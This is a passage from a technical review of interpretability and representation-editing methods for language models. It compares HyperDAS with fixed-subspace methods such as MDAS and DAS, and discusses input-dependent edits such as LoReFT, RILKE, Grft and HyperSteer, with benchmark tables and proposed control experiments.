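where $L_{\text{RAVEL}}$ is the cross-entropy on the labels. The weight $\lambda$ is 0 for the first half of training and then rises linearly to 1.5, so it would be 0.75 three quarters of the way through. For a single model trained on all five entity types, Sun and colleagues used a range from 0.75 to 1.5, again starting at the halfway point. They explain that the model can then find a stable solution with soft edits before it has to settle on single tokens.

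### Too little sparsity and too much

Sun and colleagues show the effect of too little or too much sparsity loss by comparing three models on a pair of prompts about occupations. One had none, one had a suitable amount and one had too much. With soft weights, all three reached a Disentangle score of about 94%, so that score doesn't indicate how snapping will affect each model.

Without the sparsity loss, the model copied the state at the last token of the entity's name in the counterfactual prompt into most of the tokens in the base prompt. For Vienna, this would mean copying from "Paris" into "Vie", "nna" and "is" together. The model can easily learn this solution because the scoring formula gives all base tokens the same highest-scoring counterfactual token, and nothing penalizes selecting it for many of them. This model performs adequately when many base tokens may share one counterfactual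 token, but not when snapping keeps only one of the edits.

With too much sparsity loss, the model blended all the hidden states of the counterfactual prompt. The loss allows this because it penalises too much total weight on a counterfactual token, but not a base token spreading its weight over too many counterfactual tokens. For example, if "Vie", "nna" and "is" each place a third of their weight on each of "I", "love" and "Paris", every counterfactual token has a total weight of exactly 1 and the penalty is zero. Blending can avoid the penalty in this way whenever the base prompt has no more visible tokens than the counterfactual prompt. A heavy penalty probably drives training towards this solution, since blending removes the penalty and still leaves a flexible edit that can produce the right answers.

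Sun and colleagues report that snapping the blended solution makes the model fail entirely. When the weights are nearly equal, tiny differences determine which pair snapping selects. A full swap with that one token then replaces a mixture to which the token contributed only a third.

The gap also means that a low sparsity loss doesn't guarantee all-or-nothing choices. If two base tokens each place half their weight on "Paris", the total is 1 and there is no penalty, but snapping turns one half-strength edit into a full swap and deletes the other. Measuring the score again after snapping is the dependable check, and Sun and colleagues evaluate HyperDAS this way.

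### Settings, and what remains a manual choice

Sun and colleagues tried ranks from 32 to 2048 and chose 128, which is about 3% of the 4096 dimensions. They trained a separate model for each entity type and a single model on all five types, each for five epochs. The paper gives the learning rate as between $2\times10^4$ and $2\times10^5$, but the exponents must be missing their minus signs, because training would fail at rates that large. For the model on all entity types, the appendix gives $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-4}$.

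HyperDAS uses the same rank and layer for every input. It edits one layer at a time, and Sun and colleagues compared layers by running it on 16 of them, every second layer starting from the embeddings. HyperDAS therefore replaces the search over token positions but not the search over layers, even though its hypernetwork reads from every layer.

The hypernetwork reads from the entity's name in the counterfactual prompt at layers 7, 15 and 29, but where it writes in the base prompt depends strongly on the layer. At layer 7, its choices are erratic and sometimes fall on the marker that opens the text. At layer 15, it writes to the entity's name. At layer 29, it often writes to punctuation in prompts formatted as JSON. One plausible reason is that, by layer 29, information about the city's country has already moved from its name to later tokens. Changing the name's hidden state would then come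 too late to affect the answer, and the edit would have to be made at a later token.

### What the subspace depends on

The hypernetwork computes $v$ from the description and the hidden states of both runs, so the chosen subspace can depend on all of these. The wording of the two prompts affects the subspace only through the hidden states.

Vienna may therefore get one country subspace when paired with "I love Paris" and a different one when paired with a sentence about Tokyo. Swapping the base and counterfactual prompts can also change the subspace, because the hypernetwork processes them with separate cross-attention modules. The token scores have a similar asymmetry. A symmetric variant of HyperDAS reduces it by randomly flipping the order of the two states in $F$ during training.

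HyperDAS also needs a counterfactual prompt at test time, because it can't compute $R$ until that prompt has gone through the target model. DAS needs one to supply the new value, but its subspace is already fixed, so a researcher can inspect the country subspace or measure a single hidden state along it without choosing a second city. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement. Its method, which the paper calls a simplification of HyperDAS, reads one layer of one prompt and outputs a vector to add to the hidden state.

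Neither loss directly rewards varying $v$ between prompts, so training could also produce a hypernetwork whose $v$ depends almost entirely on the description and barely changes between pairs of cities.

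## Does choosing the subspace per input beat a fixed subspace?

On RAVEL, HyperDAS beats MDAS, the best fixed-subspace method at the time, by 8.7 points on average. But HyperDAS also chooses its own token positions, while MDAS always edits the last token of the entity's name. The gain could come from better positions, better subspaces or differences in training. Ablations, which remove one part of a method, are available only for cities. There, more than half of the gain remains when the subspace can no longer depend on the prompts.

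### Scores by entity type

Sun and colleagues ran both methods on Llama3-8B and reported results from the best layer between 10 and 15 for each. The table also includes the symmetric variant of HyperDAS, which is designed to select positions by the same rule in both prompts. Each cell lists scores as Cause / Iso.

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS, one per type | HyperDAS, one for all | Symmetric, one per type | Symmetric, one for all |
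|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 58.8 / 90.5 | 76.9 / 90.9 | 16.8 / 94.7 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 47.6 / 92.0 | 59.2 / 88.4 | 2.0 / 98.8 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 75.7 / 82.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 | 6.1 / 97.3 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 92.9 / 94.5 | 94.8 / 97.5 | 21.6 / 99.3 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 86.9 / 95.8 | 42.3 / 82.9 | 13.6 / 97.8 |
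| Average Disentangle | 76.0 | 84.7 | 80.7 | 76.9 | 54.8 |

An edit with no effect has a Disentangle score of about 50. Measured from that baseline, MDAS is roughly halfway to a perfect score, and HyperDAS with one model per type is about 70% of the way there.

Cities and verbs account for about four fifths of the gain. The Disentangle score rises by 15.5 points for cities and 19 for verbs, and in both cases Cause and Iso improve by similar amounts. For physical objects it rises by 3.5 points, all from Cause. For occupations it rises by about 5 points, all from Iso. Both methods change the targeted occupation attribute about half the time, but HyperDAS almost never changes other attributes.

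For Nobel laureates, HyperDAS gains half a point. The test set has 6,754 Cause examples and 7,600 Iso examples, so sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size. Both methods change the targeted attribute in only about 56% of cases, so HyperDAS had plenty of room to improve on this entity type.

The single model for all types is still ahead of MDAS on average, but it scores about 5 points lower on Nobel laureates. Its published average of 80.7 also seems to be wrong, because the ten scores in its column average 81.7. Oddly, its Cause score on occupations is 25 points higher than that of the HyperDAS trained on occupations alone, while its Iso score is 17 points lower. Both models have the same architecture, so the data mix and training settings can greatly change the balance between the two scores. This is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points, especially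 as Sun and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across repeated training runs.

They also compared the methods on cities at 16 layers. HyperDAS was ahead at every layer, and both methods peaked around layer 15.

### The symmetric variant and the tokens it picks

If a token holds a city's country, it should be the right place both to read the country from and to write a new one to. HyperDAS doesn't enforce this when it scores token pairs. The symmetric variant randomly flips the two states, which encourages it to apply the same criterion to both, but this affects only the choice of tokens. The subspace doesn't need flipping because every swap already reads and writes with the same $R$.

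Sun and colleagues counted which tokens HyperDAS selected in city names that are three tokens long. Standard HyperDAS reads from the last token in at least 95% of counterfactual prompts but tends to write to the second-last token in the base prompt. The symmetric variant tends to select the last token in both. So where standard HyperDAS locates a city's country depends on whether the city appears in the base prompt or the counterfactual prompt.

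MDAS also uses the last token in both prompts, so the symmetric variant comes close to the missing experiment of running HyperDAS at the positions MDAS uses. The variant's Disentangle score on cities is 83.9, compared with 66.9 for MDAS and 82.4 for standard HyperDAS. If the token counts for three-token names are typical of cities in general, better positions can't explain most of the gain over MDAS. The match isn't exact, though, because the symmetric variant, unlike MDAS, can also edit additional tokens or leave a prompt unedited.

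Verbs give the opposite result. The symmetric variant scores 62.6 on them, 14 points below MDAS and 33 below standard HyperDAS. Verbs may need different tokens for reading and writing, which would make position very important for them, or that training run may have gone badly. A bad run is plausible because the symmetric variant clearly failed when trained on all entity types. In that setting, it left other attributes alone in 95% to 99% of cases but changed the targeted attribute in only 2% to 22%, so its average of 54.8 is close to the score for doing nothing.

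### What remains when parts of HyperDAS are removed

Sun and colleagues tested three reduced versions of HyperDAS on cities.

| Version | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HyperDAS | 70.8 | 93.9 | 82.4 |
| No cross-attention to the target model | 68.2 | 83.9 | 76.1 |
| No subspace (swaps whole hidden states) | 0.8 | 97.4 | 49.1 |
| No hypernetwork (looks up a stored vector for each concept) | 15.1 | 46.9 | 31.0 |

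The version without cross-attention is the most informative. Its hypernetwork receives only the description, so the concept encoding $q$ and the reflection vector $v$ are the same for every pair of cities, giving it one subspace per concept, like MDAS. It can still select tokens separately for each pair, because the token scores use the hidden states in the edited layer.

This version scores 9.2 points higher than MDAS and 6.3 lower than full HyperDAS, so about 60% of the gain on cities doesn't require a subspace that varies with the prompts. The other 6.3 points may not all come from the subspace, because HyperDAS also uses $q$ to choose tokens, and removing cross-attention leaves less information for that choice too. Most of the loss is in Iso, which falls by 10 points, while Cause falls by 2.6. We would expect better isolation from a subspace fitted to each pair, but also from a selector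 that had learned to predict which attribute the base prompt asks about.

The version without a subspace almost never changes an answer, which is surprising for a method that can swap whole hidden states. It probably learned not to intervene, because a whole-state swap would often spoil the Iso examples, which make up 59% of the training data for cities, and the selector can't tell which examples those are. The result is good evidence that HyperDAS needs a subspace, but it doesn't show whether the subspace has to change between inputs.

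The version without a hypernetwork, which uses a lookup table instead, scores far below an edit with no effect. It also scores 45 points below the version without cross-attention, which reaches 76.1. The table can store any vector for each concept, including the exact vectors that the version without cross-attention computes from the descriptions, so it could have matched that score. The gap must therefore come from difficulties in training, and it doesn't show that computing the encoding with a transformer is essential.

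The results for cities fit into a rough grid of Disentangle scores:

| | One subspace per concept | Subspace can vary with the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the last token of the name | 66.9 (MDAS) | 83.9 (symmetric HyperDAS) |
| Learned positions | 76.1 (no cross-attention) | 82.4 (full HyperDAS) |

The effects in the grid are inconsistent. Letting the subspace vary adds 17 points in the top row and 6.3 in the bottom row. Learning the positions adds 9.2 points in the left column but subtracts 1.5 in the right.

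One reason may be that MDAS differs from the other three in more than position and subspace. MDAS trains a separate matrix for each attribute, weights the two kinds of training example differently, and always makes exactly one full-strength swap. HyperDAS trains on all the attributes of an entity type together, so $R'$ learns from many more examples than any single MDAS matrix. These differences are absent from the bottom row, so 6.3 points is the better estimate of what reading the prompts adds on cities.

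None of the three ablations uses learned positions with an unreflected subspace, so Sun and colleagues' results don't establish that choosing the subspace for each input makes HyperDAS better than MDAS.

### What the reflection vectors have in common

The reflection vectors give some evidence of what the subspace depends on. Sun and colleagues collected them for the test examples on cities, sampled 1,000 for each attribute, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs. All the vectors were fairly similar, but those for the same attribute were more similar to each other than to those for other attributes. The vectors for correct predictions formed one cluster per attribute when plotted along their main directions of variation. Latitude and longitude had highly similar vectors.

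This pattern suggests that $v$ depends more on the named concept than on the particular prompts. This is consistent with the ablation, in which HyperDAS kept most of its advantage over MDAS even when it used a single $v$ per concept.

A high cosine similarity also limits how different two subspaces can be. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are at an angle $\theta$, applying one reflection after the other rotates a single plane by $2\theta$ and leaves every direction perpendicular to that plane unchanged. This rotation maps one subspace onto the other, so no direction in the first subspace is more than $2\theta$ away from the second. With a cosine of 0.95, $\theta$ is about 18 degrees and the subspaces differ by at most about 36 degrees. If the subspaces for latitude and longitude are nearly the same, changing a city's latitude should often change its longitude as well.

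The published formula is another reason the subspaces for different concepts overlap so much. If the code follows it, any two of these subspaces share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions. If each of the six city attributes had one vector, all six subspaces would share at least 122. HyperDAS would then swap those 122 dimensions, and any information in them, whether the description named the country, the language or the timezone.

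But the Iso score on cities is 93.9, so swapping the shared dimensions can't be changing many answers. Most of the 128 dimensions are therefore probably irrelevant to the six attributes, at least at the tokens HyperDAS selects. Editing the country and editing the language would then differ only in at most two directions in each subspace, plus any difference in the selected tokens. In that case, HyperDAS would need far fewer than 128 dimensions for a concept. Swapping only the shared dimensions would test this, since the model's answers should stay the same if those dimensions are irrelevant.

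### Controls that would separate the causes

Three experiments would show how much of the gain comes from choosing a subspace for each input.

- **A fixed subspace with learned positions.** This means training one matrix per concept, as in MDAS, together with HyperDAS's token selector. Simply removing the reflection from HyperDAS wouldn't be a fair test, because every concept would then have to share $R'$. If the fixed matrices reached 84.7 on average, HyperDAS's advantage would come from its positions or its training, not from the reflection.
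- **One $v$ per concept.** This experiment can use a HyperDAS that is already trained. For each concept, the researcher replaces all the reflection vectors with a typical one and keeps the original token choices. A plain average of the vectors could fail because $v$ and $-v$ give the same reflection but cancel when added. Averaging the matrices $vv^\top/(v^\top v)$ and taking the leading direction avoids this problem.
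- **Shuffled vectors.** The researcher gives each pair of prompts the $v$ that HyperDAS computed for another pair with the same concept, again keeping the token choices. Every vector is then one that the network really produced. If the score stays the same, fitting $v$ to the prompts contributes nothing. If it drops sharply, HyperDAS depends on that fit. Shuffling between concepts as well would show how large a drop to expect from a wrong subspace.

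The last two experiments take little compute because they need no new training. The first needs a way to choose positions that doesn't involve the subspace. *PLOT* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, pointing out that DAS is powerful only once someone has proposed a site in the network. It looks for sites with optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections with the least total mismatch. Training DAS at the sites it finds would keep the subspace fixed without anyone having to choose the site by hand.

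### What HyperDAS costs

Sun and colleagues measured the computation needed for one pass through the training data on the country attribute. HyperDAS needed 468,923 trillion operations, 2.4 times the 193,833 trillion that MDAS needed. This comparison applies if the researcher already knows where to intervene. Training MDAS at three candidate positions to find the best one would take more computation than training HyperDAS once.

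Memory works the other way for large numbers of attributes. Llama3-8B takes up 16 GB. HyperDAS adds 52 GB however many attributes it covers, for a total of 68 GB, while MDAS adds 4.1 GB per attribute. For the 23 attributes in RAVEL, MDAS would need

$$16 + 23 \times 4.1 = 110.3 \text{ GB}.$$

MDAS and HyperDAS use the same amount of memory when $4.1n = 52$, or $n \approx 12.7$, so HyperDAS uses less from 13 attributes upwards. For the 20 attributes in Sun and colleagues' data, MDAS would need 98 GB.

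HyperDAS uses less memory than MDAS only when a single model covers all entity types, and that model scores 80.7. Separate HyperDAS models for each type score 84.7 but need more memory than MDAS, because no entity type in RAVEL has more than six attributes, and six MDAS subspaces need about 41 GB, compared with 68 GB for HyperDAS.

The 110.3 GB figure also assumes that all the MDAS subspaces are trained at once. Training them one after another needs only about 20 GB. A finished matrix with 128 rows takes up about 2 MB in 32-bit numbers, so 23 of them are easy to store. HyperDAS therefore saves memory only when many concepts are trained in parallel.

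### Fixed subspaces have improved

MDAS was the best method on RAVEL when Sun and colleagues ran their comparison, but it may not have found the best fixed subspaces. Later work on the MIB benchmark suggests that better training can improve a fixed subspace considerably.

The BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models held a competition based on MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the track on locating causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. The "non-linear" method passes the rotated coordinates through a small neural network during training. The "orthogonal" method leaves out that network and applies only tanh, which squeezes each coordinate to between −1 and 1.

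The table gives interchange intervention accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B for the three city attributes in MIB. Each score is an average over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. The rows for random subspaces and PSI come from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), which introduced PSI, another method for learning a fixed subspace.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
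|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Random subspace | 62 (62) | 51 (51) | 56 (57) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| PSI | 64 (77) | 54 (63) | 60 (67) |
| Orthogonal | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Non-linear | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

The two competition entries scored 8 to 12 points higher than DAS on every attribute. On two-digit addition, however, the orthogonal method scored 53 for the carried 1, compared with 54 for DAS.

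Despite its name, the non-linear method seems to use an ordinary linear subspace at test time. Arad and colleagues state that the small network is active only during training, which leaves the rotation learned by DAS. They don't specify whether the orthogonal method keeps its tanh at test time, but with an exact inverse this would make no difference. Tanh acts on each coordinate separately. Swapping a coordinate after tanh and then undoing the tanh gives

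$$\tanh^{-1}\!\big(\tanh((Rh')_i)\big) = (Rh')_i,$$

which is the value that an ordinary swap writes. In either case, the entry consists of one trained map per variable, and the map doesn't depend on the prompts. If the inverse is exact, both methods therefore gain their points from a better fixed subspace.

Arad and colleagues caution that expressive training methods may learn a variable the model doesn't use, and they ask for more controls. Still, changing only how a fixed subspace was trained improved its results on MIB by about as much as HyperDAS improved on MDAS's results on RAVEL.

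### PSI and the effect of training data

PSI (Programmable Semantic Interventions) also learns one linear subspace per variable, but it doesn't need a prepared set of counterfactual answers. Instead, the researcher specifies the possible answers and a rule for how the answer should change. For a multiple-choice question, the possible answers are the four option labels, and the rule is that the base prompt's answer should move to the position of the counterfactual prompt's answer.

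The training targets come from the model itself. PSI runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and records how the model divides its probability among the listed answers, say 82% on the second option and 6% on each of the others. It then swaps the subspace into the base run and adjusts $R$ until the base run produces the same split. For city attributes, the answer should change only if the base prompt asks about the edited attribute.

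PSI does about as well as DAS on multiple-choice questions but worse on all three city attributes in both models that Muratore and Mathis tested. They attribute this to weak targets. The list for cities contains every country, continent and language, and the model often spreads its probability widely over them. For continents, the correct answer gets the highest probability for only 43.8% of prompts.

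Muratore and Mathis's experiments on multiple-choice questions show how much the comparison depends on training data. At one site in Gemma-2-2B, shuffling the pairing of base and counterfactual prompts lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points, while drawing the counterfactual prompts from a smaller pool lowered it by 5.6. They also found that the published DAS baselines had fewer training updates than PSI. With equal training, DAS scored 91.7% at that site and PSI scored 90.2%, so PSI's lead in some of the published comparisons probably reflects its longer training. HyperDAS may similarly benefit from training on all of an entity type's attributes together.

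PSI also has a version that adapts the edit to the input while keeping the subspace fixed. It uses a learned matrix $G$ to compare the requested answer with the model's current one and compute how far to move along each direction of the subspace, and it needs no counterfactual prompt. On held-out multiple-choice questions, the model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time. The same kind of edit reached 81.7% in a DAS subspace of equal rank and 34.2% in a random one.

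### Why the two sets of scores don't compare

The tests differ too much to compare the orthogonal method's 84, 70 and 72 with HyperDAS's 82.4 on cities. Sun and colleagues used Llama3-8B, while the MIB scores come from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. MIB covers three attributes of cities, and HyperDAS's score also includes latitude, longitude and timezone. MIB's main scores are averages over all layers, including those where the attribute is hard to edit, whereas Sun and colleagues report the best layer from a narrow range.

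The scores also have different baselines. On MIB, a random subspace gets 62% for continents but 51% for countries. An edit that changes nothing passes on the half of the pairs where the answer should stay the same. It also passes on the other pairs when both cities have the same value for the edited attribute, which probably happens more often for continents than for countries. A score of 70 therefore means something different for each attribute, and neither is equivalent to a score of 70 on Disentangle.

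HyperDAS doesn't fit easily into MIB's format either, because the map in an entry takes a single hidden state, while HyperDAS computes its subspace from both prompts.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests a method with some local adaptation on MIB. The method divides activation space into local regions and learns from unlabelled activations, then uses labelled examples to select the components that matter for a variable. On MIB's validation data for multiple-choice questions and city attributes, it beat the other unsupervised methods and was often competitive with the supervised ones. This is encouraging for local structure, particularly since Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders, which also learn without labels, did no better than individual neurons. But the result doesn't show how much adapting to the input helps, because the method also differs from DAS in how it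 learns its directions.

The most useful comparison would evaluate the stronger fixed subspaces on HyperDAS's test. A researcher could train the orthogonal method on Sun and colleagues' data for all five entity types, with the same model and layers, and apply it at the tokens that HyperDAS selects.

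## What other methods fit the edit to the input?

HyperDAS fits the subspace and the token positions to each pair of prompts. Other methods adjust different parts of the general edit,

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\, R^\top (z - R h).$$

For each input, some methods pick $R$ from a stored list, some vary the strength $\alpha$, and some generate the whole added vector. They are usually meant to control a model's output rather than to find where the model represents a concept. They also learn or compute the new value instead of copying it from a counterfactual prompt.

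### Choosing from a list of stored edits

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT) in 2024 as a cheap way to adapt a model to a task without changing its weights. The edit is

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top (W h + b - R h).$$

This is the interchange intervention with $Wh + b$ in place of $Rh'$. Training fits $R$, the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ to examples of the desired output. At rank 4 in a model with $d = 4096$, the three contain 32,772 parameters in total.

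The subspace is fixed, but the value written into it depends on the input. For example, let $R = (1,0,0)$, $W = (0,0,2)$ and $b = -1$. For $h = (1,2,3)$ the new first coordinate is $2 \times 3 - 1 = 5$, so the edited state is $(5,2,3)$. For $h = (1,2,1)$ the new first coordinate is 1, as before, so the state does not change.

One LoReFT edit may struggle with several tasks at once, because a change that helps one can hurt another. Zhou (2025), in *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models*, therefore trained several edits together with a router, a small network that decides which ones to apply. The method, CS-ReFT, computes

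$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, R_i^\top (W_i h + b_i - R_i h).$$

The experiment used four edits, and the router switched each one on or off. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, a judge preferred Llama-2-7B's answers to reference answers 93.94% of the time with CS-ReFT and 85.60% of the time with a single LoReFT edit.

That gain is weak evidence for routing because CS-ReFT has 2.5 times as many trained parameters as the LoReFT baseline by Zhou's count, and Zhou reports no test of the four edits without the router. The count also seems to omit the router, because it comes to about 660,000 parameters (0.0098% of the model), while the first layer of the router as described has 8.4 million weights.

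A more basic problem is that the router reads only the first token. In Llama-2, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the first token's state contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. If every prompt begins with the same start marker, the router makes the same choice each time and CS-ReFT becomes a fixed edit. The edits may also interfere with each other, since the training objective doesn't require the rows of one $R_i$ to be orthogonal to those of another. According to the acknowledgements, an AI system called Zochi ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and human experts checked the code and results.

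RILKE has a more convincing way to choose. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, designed it for models that need many factual corrections over their lifetime. It trains a separate LoReFT edit $\Phi_j$ for each correction and stores it with $h_j$, the hidden state at the last token of the query. For a new query with hidden state $h$, it finds the most similar stored state,

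$$j^* = \arg\max_j \frac{h^\top h_j}{\|h\|\,\|h_j\|},$$

and applies $\Phi_{j^*}$ if the similarity is above 0.9. Otherwise it leaves the query alone. The last token can attend to the whole query, so this choice does depend on what the user asked.

To make the edits work on paraphrases, Liu and colleagues add random noise to the hidden state during training and penalise any resulting change in the model's predictions. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared the model's answers with the intended text on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. RILKE scored 1.000 on the original queries and 0.963 on paraphrases. Without the noise penalty, its paraphrase score was 0.909. WISE, the best competing method on paraphrases, scored 0.681 on the original queries and 0.673 on paraphrases. After RILKE's edits, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 62.2%,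 down from 63.3% before editing.

RILKE selected the right edit for over 93% of paraphrases and no edit for over 98% of unrelated queries. On a set of 3,000 short facts, however, it left unrelated answers unchanged 94% of the time, compared with 100% for WISE.

Liu and colleagues also grouped similar facts and trained one shared edit per group, the closest they come to a fixed edit. Sharing cut storage from 96.1 to 29.4 MiB and lowered the paraphrase score from 0.963 to 0.901. It works this well because related facts need similar edits. When they trained edits separately, queries with more similar hidden states had more similar matrices $R$. The edited subspaces carry new answers, though, so they aren't necessarily where the model stored the old ones.

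DSCA, short for Dynamic Subspace Concept Alignment, applies the idea to models that take both images and text. Das and Jena (2026), in *DSCA*, group the vectors that combine image and text into clusters, and start a new cluster whenever a vector is unusually far from the existing ones. Each cluster stands for a concept and gets its own subspace, spanned by the directions along which its members vary most. Before computing these directions, DSCA removes what earlier subspaces already cover, which keeps the subspaces nearly at right angles. The edit is

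$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_k w_k\, \Gamma_k(h)\, R_k^\top (W_k h + b_k - R_k h).$$

DSCA computes the weights $w_k$ in two steps. It first discards concepts whose typical image differs too much from the current one, then weights the remaining concepts by how similar their combined vectors are. $\Gamma_k(h)$ is a diagonal matrix of gates between 0 and 1, one for each coordinate of the full vector.

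Das and Jena tested DSCA on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,000 successive edits to answers about images. The edits succeeded 96.85% of the time, and answers to unrelated questions stayed the same 98.20% of the time. LiveEdit, which routes among small modules, scored 92.93% and 96.43%. When Das and Jena dropped the right-angle requirement in an ablation, edit success fell from 98.0% to 95.8%, and the damage to unrelated answers rose from 0.5 to 2.8 points. Halving the number of subspaces had a smaller effect, lowering success to 97.0% and raising the damage to 1.7 points. They didn't test a single subspace shared by all concepts.

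DSCA's formula doesn't guarantee that concepts stay separate, although Das and Jena present this as a property of the architecture. The gates act after $R_k^\top$ has mapped the edit back to the full space, so they can move it out of its subspace. For example, if the edit is $(1,1,0)$ and the gates are 1, 0.5 and 1, the result is $(1,0.5,0)$, which has a component along $(1,-1,0)$, a direction that may belong to another concept. The weights also add up to 1 whenever at least one concept passes the image comparison, so they can't all be zero even if none of the concepts applies.

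### What a list can and can't do

Four on–off switches allow 16 combinations, and 1,000 stored facts allow 1,000 edits, plus the option of making no edit. Fractional weights allow infinitely many edits, but without DSCA's extra gates, every edit stays in the space spanned by the stored subspaces. HyperDAS can produce a new subspace for a pair of prompts it has never processed, but any two of its subspaces overlap almost completely, whereas two subspaces in a stored list can have nothing in common.

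A list is also easier to check, because a researcher can test every entry separately, whereas a hypernetwork can always produce subspaces that no one has tested. The researcher can also delete an entry without affecting the others. However, a list's behaviour changes abruptly at the boundaries. In RILKE, a query with a similarity of 0.91 gets a full edit and one with 0.89 gets none. A list also needs a new entry for each new concept, while a hypernetwork that reads descriptions might handle new concepts without further training.

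### Keeping the subspace and varying the strength

A gate can switch off an edit for inputs where it would do harm, without changing the subspace. *Towards Context-Robust LLMs* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a gate in models that answer questions using retrieved documents. If a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the model should point out the conflict and give both answers. If the document is useless, the model should ignore it. In other cases, the model already behaves well and needs no edit.

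Their method, Grft, multiplies a LoReFT edit by a gate:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sigma(w_g^\top h + b_g)\; R^\top (W h + b - R h),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. At rank 4 the gate adds about 4,100 parameters to LoReFT's 32,800. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 200 questions, half of which the model could answer without help. Each training example had a label for whether it needed an edit, and a separate loss pushed the gate towards this label.

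They also tested the same edit without a gate, and a gated version without the extra loss. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat in per cent, with the edit in layer 7.

| Document given to the model | No edit | Edit, no gate | Gate, no gate loss | Full Grft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the model, short | 34.6 | 60.4 | 41.1 | 60.9 |
| Contradicts the model, long | 25.3 | 45.4 | 36.5 | 61.2 |
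| Unrelated to the question | 53.1 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| Related but useless | 44.6 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
| Agrees with the model | 99.3 | 94.1 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| Supplies a missing fact, short | 97.3 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 98.2 |
| Supplies a missing fact, long | 97.1 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 97.0 |

This is one of the cleanest comparisons between a fixed edit and one that depends on the input, because the two versions differ only in a gate and its training signal. The gate helps mainly on good documents, where it recovers the 5 to 9 points that the fixed edit loses. On most bad documents, the fixed edit does almost as well as the gated one. The one large exception is long contradictory documents, where the gate adds 16 points.

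Zeng and colleagues got the full benefit by giving the gate its own loss, with labels for which training examples needed an edit. Without that loss, the gate does much worse than a fixed edit on contradictory documents and only partly prevents the damage on good ones, so input-dependence alone doesn't explain the result. Such a gate would be a problem when the aim is to locate a concept, because it could pass Iso tests by switching off.

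### Generating the added vector

HyperSteer drops the subspace altogether. Its hypernetwork takes a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and produces a steering vector $\Delta$, which the method adds to the hidden state at every token:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \Delta.$$

An interchange intervention sets a hidden state's coordinates in a subspace to particular values, whereas a steering vector shifts them by the same amount regardless of their values. If the hidden state already expresses the concept strongly, an interchange intervention may change little, but a steering vector still pushes it further.

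In the HyperSteer paper, Sun and colleagues compared three hypernetworks that read different inputs. The first gets only a description of the concept, so it produces one vector per concept. The second also gets the text of the prompt. The third gets the description and, through cross-attention, the model's hidden states on the prompt. They trained the hypernetworks on up to 16,000 descriptions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for following the prompt, following the description and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The fixed-edit baseline is ReFT-r1, which learns a separate steering direction for every concept.

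| Method | Gemma-2-2B, familiar concepts | Gemma-2-2B, new concepts | Gemma-2-9B, familiar concepts | Gemma-2-9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.51 | – | 0.63 | – |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| HyperSteer, description and prompt text | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| HyperSteer, description and hidden states | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| Prompting | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.09 |

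HyperSteer scores 0.23 to 0.34 higher when it has access to the hidden states than when it has only the description. Access to the text alone adds at most 0.13. With the hidden states, HyperSteer does better on concepts it wasn't trained on than ReFT-r1 does on concepts it was trained on, but prompting the model still works better for new concepts.

Fitting the vector to the prompt may not account for all of the gain. The description-only version produces a vector of length 1 and sets its strength in a separate step, while the versions that read the prompt can also set the vector's length. The best version also has a different architecture, with 22 layers instead of 26 in the smaller model. Shuffling the vectors between prompts with the same description, the control suggested above for HyperDAS, would show how much the fit to the prompt matters.

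When HyperSteer has access to the hidden states, its vectors for the same concept are closely aligned, but its vectors for different concepts are also more alike than in the description-only version. Sun and colleagues attribute this similarity to shared templates and linguistic structure in the prompts. Part of each vector may therefore help the model answer the prompt in general and have little to do with the concept.

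Training a hypernetwork saves compute only when there are many concepts. Training a single ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion operations. The number of operations HyperSteer needs per concept to reach the same loss falls towards 88 trillion as concepts are added, and the fitted curve drops below 666 trillion at about 280 concepts.

### Side effects of generated vectors

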